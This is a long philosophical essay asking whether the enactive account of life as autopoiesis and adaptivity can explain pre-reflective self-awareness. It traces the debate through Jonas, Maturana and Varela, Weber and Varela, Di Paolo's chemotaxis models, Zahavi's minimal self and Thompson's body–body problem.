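# Does biological self-production explain pre-reflective self-awareness?

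## The two meanings of "self" and the step between them

The enactive approach in philosophy and cognitive science treats the mind as an activity of living bodies. Its supporters hold that explaining life and mind requires the same concepts, including individuality, agency and value, a thesis they call life–mind continuity. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach under that name in 1991. From the start, they meant it to draw on phenomenology, the philosophical tradition founded by Edmund Husserl that studies experience from the point of view of the person having it.

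Biology and phenomenology each have a notion of self. In the biological sense, a bacterium is a self because it makes its own parts, keeps itself distinct from its surroundings and acts to preserve itself. In the phenomenological sense, there is a self wherever someone has an experience as their own. For example, a person in pain does not need to work out whose pain it is. Thompson and others have tried to connect the two, so that an account of how organisms produce themselves would also help explain why experiences belong to someone. Critics reply that these philosophers assert the connection without explaining it.

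### The cell as a self

Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana coined the word *autopoiesis*, meaning self-production, in the early 1970s. By their definition, which Thompson (2022) explains in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components. The components' interactions must keep regenerating the network that makes them, which the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo calls self-production. The components must also make the network a distinct unit with its own place in space, which Di Paolo calls self-distinction.

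A living cell meets both conditions. Chemical reactions inside the cell make its parts, including the molecules of the membrane around it. The membrane lets only some substances in and out and holds the reacting chemicals together. Without it, the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. The molecules keep changing as the cell takes in food and sheds waste, but the pattern of mutual production persists, and Maturana and Varela defined life by that pattern. They left reproduction out of the definition because, they argued, something has to exist as an individual before it can copy itself.

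Maturana and Varela thought that anything autopoietic was alive. Later researchers found the two conditions for autopoiesis too broad, because a membrane that catalyses its own production can satisfy both with no metabolism inside it and no behaviour towards its surroundings. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to regulate itself according to whether its circumstances bring it closer to or further from breakdown. For example, a bacterium looking for food swims in a straight line while the concentration of nutrient rises. When the concentration falls, the bacterium tumbles at random until it finds a direction in which the concentration rises again.

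Autopoiesis is the chemical case of a more general concept, autonomy. In an autonomous system, each process enables others and depends on others (operational closure), and the processes would run down without the network that supports them (precariousness). From the start, enactive theorists extended the idea to the nervous system. In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (2005), Thompson reasoned that an animal's sensing and moving form a closed loop, because what it senses depends on how it moves and vice versa. The extension matters because the creatures whose experience hardly anyone doubts all have nervous systems, and an account that fitted only single cells would do little to explain that experience.

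A system that can fall apart has to keep responding to events as good or bad for its own continuation. Enactive theorists call this sense-making and count it as basic cognition. Thompson's example is sucrose, which is food only in relation to an organism, such as a bacterium, whose metabolism can use it. A missile guidance system also adjusts its movements to what its sensors register, but it does not produce or maintain itself, and Thompson concludes that an observer reads mastery of tracking into it.

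On this account the cell, unlike the missile, has a point of view, but the definitions imply only that events are better or worse for the cell's survival and that the cell behaves accordingly. None of them mentions feeling. Thompson's 2022 paper distinguishes responding to a stimulus from sentience, which is the capacity to feel. Part of what makes something a feeling is that it is pleasant or unpleasant, or perhaps neutral. Nineteenth-century physiologists called any surface that responded to stimulation "sentient", and anyone who confuses their usage with the modern one will conclude without further argument that bacteria feel.

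### Awareness of an experience as one's own

Thompson introduces the phenomenological sense of self with the example of someone picking up and holding a bottle. The bottle is the object of the experience and feels distinct from the person holding it. The feeling of grasping it is not a second object, but it feels like the person's own. It comes with what Thompson calls an intrinsic "mineness", and the person doesn't have to work out whose feeling it is.

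Phenomenologists use the term "pre-reflective self-awareness" for the implicit awareness of an experience as one's own while having it, without attending to oneself. Jean-Paul Sartre's example was a person counting cigarettes. They attend to the cigarettes and give no thought to the counting, but if asked what they are doing, they can immediately answer "I am counting." In reflection, by contrast, a person makes the experience itself a topic, as a patient does when describing a pain in the foot to a doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, phenomenologists agree almost unanimously that every experience involves pre-reflective self-awareness, though they disagree about much else, including whether there is an ego.

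Some cognitive scientists and philosophers doubt that experience reaches beyond attention in this way. A person absorbed in conversation, for example, may not notice a drill outside the window for several minutes. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë hold that the person doesn't hear the drill until they notice it. Thompson holds that the person lived through the sound all along, without making an object of the sound or its effect. Even the basic description of pre-reflective experience is therefore disputed, and its defenders have looked for arguments that don't rely only on how things seem.

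The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi builds a theory of selfhood on this description. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, Zahavi (2018) identifies a minimal self with the first-personal character that pre-reflective self-awareness gives experience. Suppose someone sees an orange, then sees an apple, then remembers the apple. The object changes first, then the kind of mental act, but Zahavi says that each experience is present to this person in a way in which it is present to nobody else. For him, the minimal self is this constant manner of experiencing, not a hidden owner behind the experiences or an extra sensation that introspection could pick out.

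Zahavi and Kriegel say in *For-Me-Ness* that pre-reflective self-awareness requires no thought about oneself, no sense of one's own character and no language, so any animal with experiences has it. They also insist that it makes a difference to what experience is like. Experiencing logically requires someone who experiences, just as riding requires a horse, but this could be true without anyone feeling it. Zahavi and Kriegel further claim that an experience is *for* its subject as well as *in* its subject, and that the subject lives through it that way. They call this feature for-me-ness.

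### The regress argument

Zahavi's main argument that all experience has this character begins with an objection to a rival view, the higher-order theory of David Rosenthal, Peter Carruthers and others. On that theory, a pain or a perception becomes conscious when the mind has a further state about it.

1. Suppose that a mental state is conscious only if a further mental state takes it as an object.
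2. If the further state must itself be conscious, it needs another state about it, which needs another, and the series never ends.
3. If the further state need not be conscious, the series stops. But then two states that are not conscious on their own somehow yield a conscious one, and the theory does not explain how.
4. So the awareness must belong to the experience from the start, and it cannot consist in taking the experience as an object.

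Rosenthal accepts that the further states are usually not conscious, so the endless series does not threaten the theory as he states it. The theory still faces the complaint that it leaves the crucial thing unexplained, but a similar complaint can be made against Zahavi's view. Uriah Kriegel agrees with Zahavi that all experience involves self-awareness, but has argued that awareness without an object is too mysterious to accept except as a last resort.

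Zahavi (2007), in *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*, takes a related argument about ownership from a group of German philosophers around Dieter Henrich. A further mental state about a pain can make the pain strike someone as theirs only if it presents the pain as belonging to the same mind as itself. Recognising oneself in a mirror poses the same problem. A woman can do it only if she already knows something about herself, for instance that she is wearing a red hat, and sees that the figure in the mirror is wearing one. If she learned about the hat by recognising herself in another mirror, the same question arises about how she recognised herself there. At some point she must be acquainted with herself without having identified herself. Zahavi regards this argument, that recognising oneself as an object always presupposes another kind of self-awareness, as the central support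 for the whole position.

Schear (2009), in *Experience and self-consciousness*, denies that the regress argument supports Zahavi's conclusion. Schear argues that the regress discredits a bad picture of reflection, on which a person first finds a mental state and then works out whose it is. Someone who thinks "I see a canary" refers to herself directly, without having to work out who is seeing it. Without the bad picture, no regress arises, and ordinary experience needs only a standing capacity for such thoughts, which people use from time to time. Insisting that the self-awareness was there all along is like believing that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever the door opens.

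Schear is also unpersuaded by quick answers like the one given by the person counting in Sartre's example. A reader who is interrupted and asked whether the world is more than five minutes old says yes at once, but nobody supposes that the reader had been experiencing the world's age in the background. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that people have had years to learn about the world's age, whereas a person who hears a knock at the door can report hearing it as soon as the experience begins. They also argue that a capacity must rest on something actual, as a vase's fragility rests on the thinness of its glass, and that some creatures have experiences without being able to think about themselves.

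The point about other creatures matters most for a question about biology. Schear offers this conceptual capacity as an account of mature experience. If the account were extended to infants or fish, it would imply that they have experience but no self-awareness. Zahavi finds that unacceptable, but the regress argument does not show that it is incoherent. The argument makes a good case that self-awareness cannot always come from recognising oneself, but it does not prove that every experience includes self-awareness.

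### Rousse's objection: self-awareness and action

Rousse (2019), in *Self-awareness and self-understanding*, raises a different objection. Rousse accepts that experience involves pre-reflective self-awareness, but rejects Zahavi's claim that it is a foundation for the richer parts of a self and depends on none of them. A soccer player driving the ball between two opponents sees the gap as something to run into, without first perceiving a neutral shape and then judging it to be an opportunity. In seeing the gap this way, the player is aware of being the one who has to run. A spectator sees the same gap but doesn't feel drawn to run into it. What draws a person to act depends on that person's skills, upbringing and commitments. Together these make up a practical grasp of oneself, which Rousse calls pre-reflective self-understanding.

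Rousse argues that, in everyday life, being aware of oneself involves being aware of what the situation invites one to do. What it invites depends on one's self-understanding, so self-awareness depends on self-understanding. Self-understanding also depends on self-awareness, because a player without any self-awareness would be an automaton, to whom nothing looked inviting. In Rousse's view, separating self-awareness from involvement in a situation that already matters distorts it.

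Rousse discusses the awkward cases of meditation, deep boredom or anxiety, and some forms of schizophrenia, in which self-awareness seems to become detached from the demands of the situation. Rousse is inclined to treat these as modifications of a normally engaged condition, and concedes that a reader's verdict will depend partly on prior philosophical commitments. Zahavi could also grant that every human experience is full of practical concern and still say that its being mine is a distinct feature, just as shape and colour are distinct features although nobody sees a colour without a shape.

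An enactive philosopher may welcome the objection. If self-awareness means awareness of oneself as an agent to whom things matter, then a bacterium's response to sugar looks like a simple version of it. But "matter" means something different in each case. The soccer player experiences the gap as inviting, whereas sugar matters to the bacterium's survival, and whether the bacterium experiences anything is in dispute. Rousse starts with people who already have experience and does not try to explain how any creature came to have it.

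### From life to experience, and from experience to self-awareness

Getting from the biological self to the minimal self therefore takes two steps. The first leads from living organization to experience of any kind, and the second from experience to awareness of that experience as one's own. The two steps are easy to mistake for one because the terms "self" and "point of view" are used for both the biological self and the minimal self. Thompson distinguished the steps in 2005, writing that an account of selfhood as autonomy goes "only part way" and that one has to add a feeling of bodily selfhood.

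Zahavi makes the step from experience to self-awareness true by definition. He defines the minimal self as the first-personal character of experience and holds that a process without that character would not be an experience. It follows that whatever has experience has a minimal self, with no further biological fact needed. Zahavi says explicitly that critics must judge the claim by this definition and not by one of their own. The philosopher Marie Guillot, for instance, holds that all experience includes awareness of the experience, but that awareness of oneself, and awareness of the experience as belonging to oneself, are further features. People with schizophrenia sometimes report thoughts that someone else has put into their heads, and Guillot takes them to lack the sense that the thoughts are theirs. Zahavi answers that these people still live through the thoughts in a way nobody else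 can, and that "mineness" means no more than this. He allows that illness might well remove mineness if it meant a sense of warmth and familiarity, so his claim about all experience depends on his thin notion of self.

Only the step from life to experience remains to be explained, and Zahavi's theory does not explain it. Zahavi and Kriegel state that their claim concerns the nature of experience, not how experience comes to have that nature. For-me-ness, they write, is "just as mysterious as phenomenal consciousness", which is the fact that there is something it is like to see, taste or hurt. On their view, a biologist who wants to explain why a living thing has a minimal self must explain why it has any experience. Anyone who sides with Schear or Guillot would have to explain self-awareness as well. Zahavi's view is thus the most favourable one for the enactive project. If the project cannot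 explain experience, switching to a more demanding notion of self will not help.

### Entailment, explanation and evidence

The claim that life brings experience with it can mean several things, and an argument that succeeds for one may fail for another. Thompson makes three separate demands in his questions to earlier writers.

The strictest version of the step is entailment, which means that any system that produces itself and regulates itself adaptively must feel something. Thompson asks why there could not be purposive, self-producing agents that respond to what is good or bad for them but feel nothing. If the idea of such an agent contains no contradiction, the definition of a living system does not by itself imply experience.

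Explaining the step from life to experience requires showing how it happens. František Baluška and Arthur Reber, who believe that all cells are sentient, propose that excitable membranes, the cell's internal skeleton and certain proteins produce the sentience. Thompson objects that this leaves open how structures for sensing chemicals could generate experience. Thompson's earlier paper takes up a distinction from Susan Hurley and Alva Noë between comparative gaps in explanation, such as why an experience is like seeing and not like hearing, and the absolute gap, which is why there is any experience at all. An explanation of the step from life to experience would have to close the absolute gap.

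The question of evidence is whether there is good reason to believe that a given organism feels, even if nobody can explain why it does. Nobody can observe a bacterium's feelings, so the argument would have to be an inference to the best explanation. Thompson's test is whether biologists can explain what single cells do without assuming that the cells feel. If they can, the assumption adds nothing to their explanation. Baluška and Reber point to anaesthetics, which make people unconscious and also stop some single-celled organisms from responding to stimuli. Their critics answer that anaesthetics have many different effects on cells, so a cell that stops responding need not have lost any feeling.

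Meeting one of these demands does not meet the others. For example, strong evidence that fish feel pain would not explain why they do. Living organization could also explain experience without entailing it, if the link between them were a law of nature that might have been different.

The link between self-production and self-awareness can be claimed in two directions. The sufficiency claim is that being autopoietic and adaptive is enough for self-awareness, in which case every bacterium has a minimal self. The necessity claim is that nothing can be self-aware without being autopoietic and adaptive. Neither implies the other. Someone who thinks that only animals feel can accept the necessity claim, since animals are alive, but must reject the sufficiency claim, since bacteria are alive too. Someone who thinks that every cell feels can leave open whether something lifeless might feel as well.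 Thompson (2022) asks only whether being an organism is enough for sentience. Thompson sets aside the necessity claim, which would require judging whether robots organized differently from any organism could be sentient.

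## 1966 to 2005: how living cells came to be credited with a point of view

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger, argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that experience is as old as life. He wrote several years before Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis, but enactive philosophers later adopted much of his argument, along with his practice of describing cells in words such as "concern" and "interest". Those words can mean that a cell has norms of its own, in the sense that its way of staying alive makes some events better for it than others, or that it has experience, so that events feel better or worse to it. Between 1966 and 2005, writers who called the cell's point of view "subjective" sometimes meant the first, sometimes the second, and sometimes didn't say which.

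### Jonas's argument from metabolism

A stone lasts by keeping its matter, whereas an organism that stopped exchanging matter with its surroundings would die. From this contrast Jonas developed an argument with four steps:

1. An organism persists only by exchanging its matter. What stays the same is its form.
2. The exchange takes constant activity. The organism has to keep obtaining what it will need next, so its activity points towards the future.
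3. This activity is selective, because only some materials will do.
4. Selection requires inwardness. Without it, satisfaction and frustration would make no difference to the organism.

Jonas called the organism's condition "needful freedom", as Thompson (2004) explains in *Life and mind*. The organism is free of any particular batch of matter but still needs matter to exist.

The first step is also true of some nonliving things. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape while gas passes through it. Jonas thought that organisms differ because their form is "not the result but the cause" of how their matter is arranged (quoted in Weber and Varela, 2002, *Life after Kant*). The difference is one of degree, because a flame also helps to sustain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, though it doesn't build its own wick. In a short appendix, Jonas made an odd exception to the first step,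 claiming that DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals take no part in metabolism. Dheur and Saupe (2018), in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, reject the exception and argue that Jonas's general view is better off without it. They have a point, because an argument from metabolism to experience would be hard to defend if it left out nerve cells.

Jonas's second step is plausible if it means that what a cell does now helps it exist later. It would be much harder to defend if it meant the cell anticipates anything. The weaker reading is enough for the third step, since a cell can't live on just any molecule.

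Jonas's argument is weakest in the step from selection to inwardness. A cell membrane lets some molecules through and keeps others out, but a sieve also selects grains by size, and it has no inwardness. Jonas could reply that nothing is at stake for a sieve, whereas a cell that admits the wrong molecules may die. This difference does make sense of the idea that a cell can select well or badly. But starvation makes a difference to a bacterium whether or not it feels hungry, because the bacterium stops growing and eventually falls apart. Jonas's fourth step works only if "make a difference" already means "feel different", and then it assumes what it was supposed to show.

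Jonas also treated several kinds of inwardness as one. He was willing to call it feeling, response to stimuli or volition, and held that, whatever the name, it includes an unconditional concern to go on existing, of which the organism is at least dimly aware. But photographic film responds to light without having an interest in anything, and a newborn animal might feel warmth without any concern for its continued existence. Jonas connected passive sensitivity with self-concern by claiming that an organism affected by something foreign feels itself in being affected. This is close to what phenomenologists call pre-reflective self-awareness. If it were true of bacteria, this single claim would link life to experience and experience to self-awareness. However, it describes what being affected is like for a creature that feels, and gives no reason to think that a cell feels anything when a chemical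 affects it.

Jonas also had an argument that doesn't depend on metabolism. He reasoned that inwardness must begin somewhere in the range from bacteria to human beings and that a line partway along would be arbitrary, so he placed it "at the very beginning of life". But the lack of a sharp line doesn't show that inwardness was there from the start, just as newborns aren't adults even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one. Life probably emerged gradually from chemistry, so moving the line back to the first cells doesn't make it any easier to draw.

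Jonas, then, used "subjective" to mean having experience, however faint. His evidence for this inner side of life was people's acquaintance with their own living bodies, not a finding of biology. He reasoned that only life can know life, which critics later called anthropomorphic. In an essay translated into Czech as *Evoluce a svoboda*, he wrote that biology has to ignore life's inner side because its rules confine it to outward, physical facts. He added that life fully explained in material terms is more puzzling than life unexplained.

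### Maturana and Varela: purpose as an observer's description

Maturana and Varela began from much the same fact as Jonas, that a cell lasts by remaking itself, and drew almost the opposite conclusion. "Living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems", they wrote. By "machine" they meant any system, built or not, whose organization, together with the way its parts realize that organization, determines what it does. Their definition of autopoiesis mentions processes, components and relations of production, but no goals or functions. In their view, one reaction simply leads to another inside the cell, and purpose is something an observer adds after watching the cell and its surroundings over time, by saying that the cell swam in order to feed.

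They nevertheless called living a process of cognition. Maturana reasoned in 1970 that a system that runs through a cycle of states can continue only if the conditions for the next turn recur. The cycle therefore implies a "prediction" that they will recur, and if the prediction fails, the system disintegrates. In this sense, a cell that runs on sugar predicts more sugar. Maturana used "cognition" to mean only that a system acts in ways relevant to its own maintenance, so a cell could have cognition without purposes or feelings.

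A computer model that Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974 helps explain why they thought they could do without purposes. As Varela (1997) describes it in *Patterns of Life*, substrate particles and a few catalysts move at random on a two-dimensional grid. The catalysts turn substrate into links, the links bond into chains, and sometimes a chain closes into a loop. Substrate can pass through the loop but the catalyst can't, so new links keep forming inside. Links sometimes decay, and when this leaves a gap in the loop, new links can close it. The program contains only rules for moving, bonding and decaying, though an onlooker may want to say that the loop repairs itself in order to survive.

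In this early theory, a cell has no subjective point of view in either sense, because even its norms are part of the observer's description. *Living systems*, a later paper that contrasts the early theory with the enactive approach, agrees with the early theory on this point. It argues that the way organisms interact with their environments does not justify enactive philosophers in reintroducing purposes.

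### How Varela changed his mind

In conversations with the Dalai Lama in 1987, Varela said that an amoeba avoids some things and seeks others, much as cats and humans do, showing a difference between what it likes and what it doesn't. "In that sense, there is sentience," he said, but he also said that it had "no consciousness of pain or pleasure". Thompson reports that Varela often tried to speak for mainstream science at these meetings and kept his own less orthodox opinions separate, so these remarks may not reflect what he believed.

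The obvious reading is that the amoeba's likes and dislikes are only ways of behaving, and that it feels nothing. But Thompson suspects that Varela used "consciousness" to mean the ability to be aware of a feeling as one's own. In that case the amoeba might have feelings without being aware of them as its own. Zahavi's theory rules this out, because he holds that an experience not present to anyone as theirs would not be an experience at all. If he is right, either the amoeba feels and has a minimal self, or its "sentience" is only a pattern of behaviour.

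By 1991, in the essay "Organism: A Meshwork of Selfless Selves", Varela was crediting the cell with a self. He called such selves "selfless" because no part of an organism is in charge of the rest. An organism's unity comes from many local processes acting on one another, just as the loop in the 1974 model holds together without any particle directing the others. In *The Emergent Self* (2001), Varela called it an "apparent paradox" that selves seem so solid when the processes underneath keep shifting.

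The 1991 essay also contains the sucrose example that Thompson later used. Varela distinguished an organism's environment, which a physicist or chemist could describe without mentioning the organism, from its world, which is the environment as it bears on the organism's continued existence. Sucrose molecules are part of the environment, but they are food only in the organism's world. Varela called this difference between environment and world a "surplus of signification".

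*Patterns of Life* repeats the example, but Varela explains that the identity that gives a cell its perspective has no psychological connotations and is not the identity of a person. He writes that when something goes wrong in the cell, it acts on what is missing "so that" its identity continues, but he immediately adds that "no teleology is implied", meaning that the cell has no goal. In the work of this period, the cell therefore has a perspective but no experience and, officially, no purposes. That position is hard to maintain. If sucrose counts as food because it allows the cell to continue, then continuing already serves as a standard, and acting to meet one's own standard looks very much like having a purpose.

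Thompson emailed Varela a similar point in June 1999. Varela replied that he was "still quite suspicious" of teleology and would rather speak of sense-making than of an "elusive principle of purpose". Thompson found this unsatisfactory because sense-making is arguably itself teleological. Six months later, Varela wrote that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology", intrinsic to life in action.

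Varela never explained the change in print. Thompson attributes it to Varela's immersion in phenomenology and his study of biologists influenced by Immanuel Kant, and wonders whether terminal illness and a liver transplant also gave him a more direct sense of life's striving to continue. Varela had come to interpret familiar facts about cells differently, and no new discovery about them appears in this history.

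### Weber and Varela's "subjective perspective"

Weber and Varela published the new interpretation in 2002, the year after Varela's death, as an answer to Kant. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant called an organism a natural purpose because it is both cause and effect of itself. Its parts and the whole exist through each other. But Kant held that humans have to think of organisms this way and can't know whether organisms really are purposive. He also doubted that any future Newton would explain even a blade of grass mechanically.

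Weber and Varela think that biology and philosophy can now go further. The theory of autopoiesis describes how a material system can be the cause and effect of itself, and Jonas describes what it is to be such a system. They conclude that organisms have purposes whether or not anyone is observing them, and call this intrinsic teleology. Following Jonas closely, they argue that an organism acts from a "subject pole" partly independent of its matter, because it outlasts that matter. It can also perish, so it must always act to avoid perishing. They argue that this need gives even the simplest forms of life a "subjective perspective", from which things in the environment are attractive or repellent.

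Much in the paper suggests that the organism's perspective consists of norms. Weber and Varela define subjectivity as "the absolute interest the organism takes in his continued existence", put quotation marks around "desire" when writing about simple organisms, and say near the start that they will not take up debates about mind and body. But they also say that an individual that produces itself is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency", and they present the organism's experience as what connects human experience to the rest of nature. In these passages they sound like Jonas, who certainly meant that organisms have experience.

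If "subjective" refers to norms, Weber and Varela have a reasonable case, but it doesn't establish whether bacteria feel. If it refers to experience, they write "ipso facto" where they need an argument, and their appeal to Jonas relies on the weakest step in his reasoning. Thompson, who had worked with Varela for years, later concluded that the paper doesn't explain how value relates to sentience.

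It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond single cells. Weber and Varela deny that an animal is an autopoietic unit in the way its cells are, and say that it gets its autonomy and sense-making through its nervous system. According to *Patterns of Life*, the closed loop of sensing and moving makes the animal a single unit of behaviour, whereas a cell's chemistry makes the cell a single unit bounded in space. In this account, animals with different nervous systems have different worlds. Bony fish, birds, mammals and insects, for example, differ in the number of dimensions of their colour vision and in how finely they discriminate colours.

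An animal's self is therefore a second kind of self, and an argument about the cell's self doesn't necessarily apply to it. Perhaps experience belongs only to the second kind. Self-production would then be necessary for an animal to feel, because it keeps the animal's cells alive, but it wouldn't explain why the animal feels.

### Di Paolo's case for adaptivity

Weber and Varela tried to derive a cell's norms from autopoiesis alone. In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), Di Paolo argued that this can't work, because a system is either autopoietic or it isn't. As Thompson had put it the year before, under the theory of autopoiesis, any organism that has not disintegrated counts as adapted to its surroundings. If autopoiesis is the only source of norms, then an event is bad for an organism only if it kills it.

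Suppose a cell has 100 units of energy in reserve, uses one unit a minute and falls apart when the reserve reaches 20. Without food, it will last 80 minutes. According to the all-or-nothing norm, the cell is doing as well in the seventy-ninth minute as in the first, and eating in between would not improve its condition. But sense-making is supposed to come in degrees. Sugar should be good for a hungry bacterium well before it is about to die, and a mild poison should be bad for it even if it recovers.

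A biologist can see by the seventieth minute that the cell is in trouble, but the graded standard behind that judgment belongs to the biologist, just as Maturana and Varela had said that purposes belong to the observer. For the standard to be the cell's own, the cell must register whether its condition is improving or worsening and act on that. Di Paolo added adaptivity to autopoiesis to meet this requirement.

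The loop in the 1974 model lacks adaptivity. It is robust enough to survive the loss of a link, but it follows the same rules whether it is nearly whole or about to break down, and nothing in the program distinguishes getting worse from getting better. Jonas had not stated the need for adaptive regulation either, although Di Paolo later found it implied in his picture of the organism riding the flow of its matter like the crest of a wave.

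Di Paolo's argument makes the idea of a cell's own norms much clearer. It also gives "subjective" a meaning that doesn't involve experience, since one can define a limit, a trend and a response without mentioning feeling. A thermostat also responds to changes, but if it fails, the room gets cold and the thermostat is unharmed. An adaptive cell, by contrast, regulates the conditions of its own existence. This is a good reason to say that the norm belongs to the cell, but not to say that the cell feels anything when it is close to the limit.

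### The bacterium in a sugar gradient

The standard example is the bacterium that runs and tumbles its way towards sugar. In his account of sucrose, Varela assumes that swimming and feeding go together, but for decades most biologists thought they were separate in an important respect. In *Escherichia coli*, the common gut bacterium, membrane receptors detect a chemical, and a signalling pathway compares its present concentration with its concentration a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium keeps running. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and is not attracted to some that it metabolises extensively.

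Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, call this picture metabolism-independent because, although metabolism builds the receptors and propellers, how well it is running at a given moment doesn't affect where the bacterium goes. This is awkward for the enactive account, because a bacterium swimming towards something useless does exactly what it does when swimming towards food. Natural selection may explain why it has those receptors, but then the standard of good and bad comes from the history of the species, not from the cell's self-regulation.

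Other evidence fits the enactive account better. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble food but that it can't metabolise, and blocking its metabolism of one attractant ends its attraction to that chemical only. Researchers have also seen *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, which Adler had listed among the foods that failed to attract it.

Egbert and colleagues simulated a very simple cell to find out how much behaviour metabolism could produce unaided. A catalyst inside the cell combines an energy source with raw material to make more of itself, plus some waste. The catalyst also breaks down, so its concentration falls when supplies run short. At each time step the cell runs straight ahead or tumbles to a random new direction, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the catalyst's concentration. The cell has no receptors and no signalling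 pathway. It tumbles so often when its metabolism is running well that it hardly moves, but if its metabolism is running poorly, it wanders at random until it reaches a better place.

Egbert and colleagues call this strategy selective stopping. It is cruder than climbing a gradient, because the cell never compares one moment with the next and has no way of telling in which direction the supplies increase. They spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square 200 units wide and let them run in six different environments, in which the cells did not use up the resources:

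- With both resources most concentrated at one spot, the cells gathered around it.
- When a second pair of usable resources was available everywhere, the cells mostly stayed where they were and no longer gathered at the spot.
- With a different pair of resources in each of two corners, the cells gathered in both. Halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical that blocked the use of one pair, and the cells left that corner but not the other.
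- In a uniformly rich environment, the cells moved away from high concentrations of a metabolic poison.
- Some cells wandered through a strip containing an ingredient they needed in order to use a resource elsewhere. That resource attracted them afterwards, but not the cells that had missed the strip.
- With two resources increasing in different directions and a poison in between, the cells collected where the combination allowed their metabolism to keep going, and not where either resource was most plentiful.

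The first four results match observations of real bacteria. The last two are most relevant to the idea of a cell's own norms, because whether a chemical attracts a cell depends on what the cell has already taken in and what else is around it, as Varela's distinction between environment and world would suggest. *Behavioral metabolution*, a follow-up model by the same researchers, describes the link between metabolism and behaviour as an "intrinsic evaluation" of new situations, such as a first encounter with a compound that activates a new metabolic pathway. The cell can respond to such a compound before a receptor for it has evolved.

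The model is still a proof of concept. Egbert and colleagues chose its constants by hand, partly so that it would display the effects they were interested in, and they do not claim that any bacterium works this way. The simulated cell doesn't make its own membrane, so it is not fully autopoietic. It also responds to the current level of its catalyst, not to whether that level is rising or falling, so it only roughly approximates adaptivity as Di Paolo had defined it. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial chemotaxis*, found that simple cells that respond only to their metabolism fail in some situations to behave in ways that would prolong their survival, as do simple cells that respond only to their surroundings.

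Only a few chemical concentrations and a rule for tumbling determine how the simulated cells move, but someone watching them leave a poisoned area might well say that they dislike the poison. The simulation supports the claim that a simple metabolism could give a cell norms of its own, but it weakens the case for inferring feeling from the same behaviour. Real bacteria might still feel something, though swimming away from poison is poor evidence that they do.

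## 2001 to 2007: Thompson's route from the organism to the experiencing body

In 1994, Varela and Thompson began planning a successor to *The Embodied Mind*, their 1991 book with Rosch. Varela died in May 2001, and Thompson rewrote the new book alone. He set out his position first in a 2004 tribute to Varela and a 2005 paper, then at length in *Mind in Life* (2007). His position is more cautious than Jonas's. He argued that every living thing has cognition, in a broad sense that doesn't imply feeling. But he doubted that a cell has pre-reflective self-awareness, and he looked to the nervous system and phenomenology to account for it.

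### The body–body problem

The philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that if mental processes are physical processes, then there is something it is like to undergo certain physical processes, and that nobody understands how this can be so. In the 2004 tribute, Thompson replaced "physical" with "bodily" and thought the change made a difference. Many philosophers define consciousness as felt qualities that no description of structure and function can capture, and the body as structure and function, so the two have nothing in common. Given those definitions, no discovery about bodies could close the gap between them.

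People know their own bodies in two ways, and the word "bodily" covers both. Phenomenologists use the German word *Körper* for the body as a material thing and *Leib* for the body as something that lives and feels. A physiotherapist can measure how far a patient's knee bends while the patient feels the same knee bending. Thompson asks how a living body can also be a lived body, which he calls the body–body problem.

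Thompson claims that this reformulation has two advantages. It places the gap between two kinds of embodiment instead of two kinds of reality, and it makes the gap no longer absolute, because nobody can describe either side without mentioning life. In *Précis of Mind in Life*, Thompson (2011) locates the gap more exactly. There seems to be no mystery in seeing a material object, with its limbs, organs and brain, as a living body. The gap lies between seeing it as alive and seeing it as feeling and acting. Thompson calls the lived body a "performance" of the living body, meaning something the organism does rather than an extra part of it.

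The restatement helps by dropping definitions that ruled out an explanation from the start. It also gives researchers more specific things to compare, such as how a body controls its movements and how it feels to move.

It is less clear that the gap has become smaller. Biologists use "life" to mean metabolism and self-regulation, but the "lived" in "lived body" refers to living through an experience. If the word has two meanings, using it for both the organism and the experiencing body doesn't bring them closer together. Thompson replies that the biological account is incomplete because a living being already has an "interiority" of its own. But "interiority" is as ambiguous as Weber and Varela's "subjective". If it refers to norms, the gap between norms and feeling is unchanged, and anyone who can imagine a human body living normally without feeling anything can still ask Nagel's question.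 If it refers to feeling, the gap disappears only because life has been defined to include feeling.

Thompson did not claim to have closed the gap. In the preface to *Mind in Life*, he offers no new theory of consciousness and aims to enrich the resources philosophers and scientists have for addressing the problem. In the *Précis*, he leaves it to science to find out how the processes of a living body come to make up a subjective point of view. For Thompson, the central problem is how selfhood as a way of existing relates to selfhood as a structure of experience. These are other names for the biological self and the minimal self.

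### From self-production to cognition

Thompson began with the living body. In 2004 Thompson expanded Varela's idea that living is sense-making into an argument with five steps:

1. Being alive, in its minimal form, is being autopoietic.
2. Because its processes form a closed circle, an autopoietic system is an individual, or self, in the form of a living body.
3. A self of this kind necessarily comes with a world, made up of whatever it can interact with.
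4. Having such a self and such a world amounts to sense-making. Things in the organism's world have significance and "valence", meaning that they attract or repel it.
5. Sense-making is cognition in a minimal sense, because the organism senses and moves in ways that keep it alive.

Di Paolo's objection that autopoiesis is all-or-nothing affects the first and fourth steps, and Thompson accepted it. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Thompson (2011) defends an amended version in which autopoiesis and adaptivity together are necessary and sufficient for life and sufficient for mind. He adds that adaptivity is an elaboration of autopoiesis, not a separate ingredient, because an adaptive cell regulates its own self-production.

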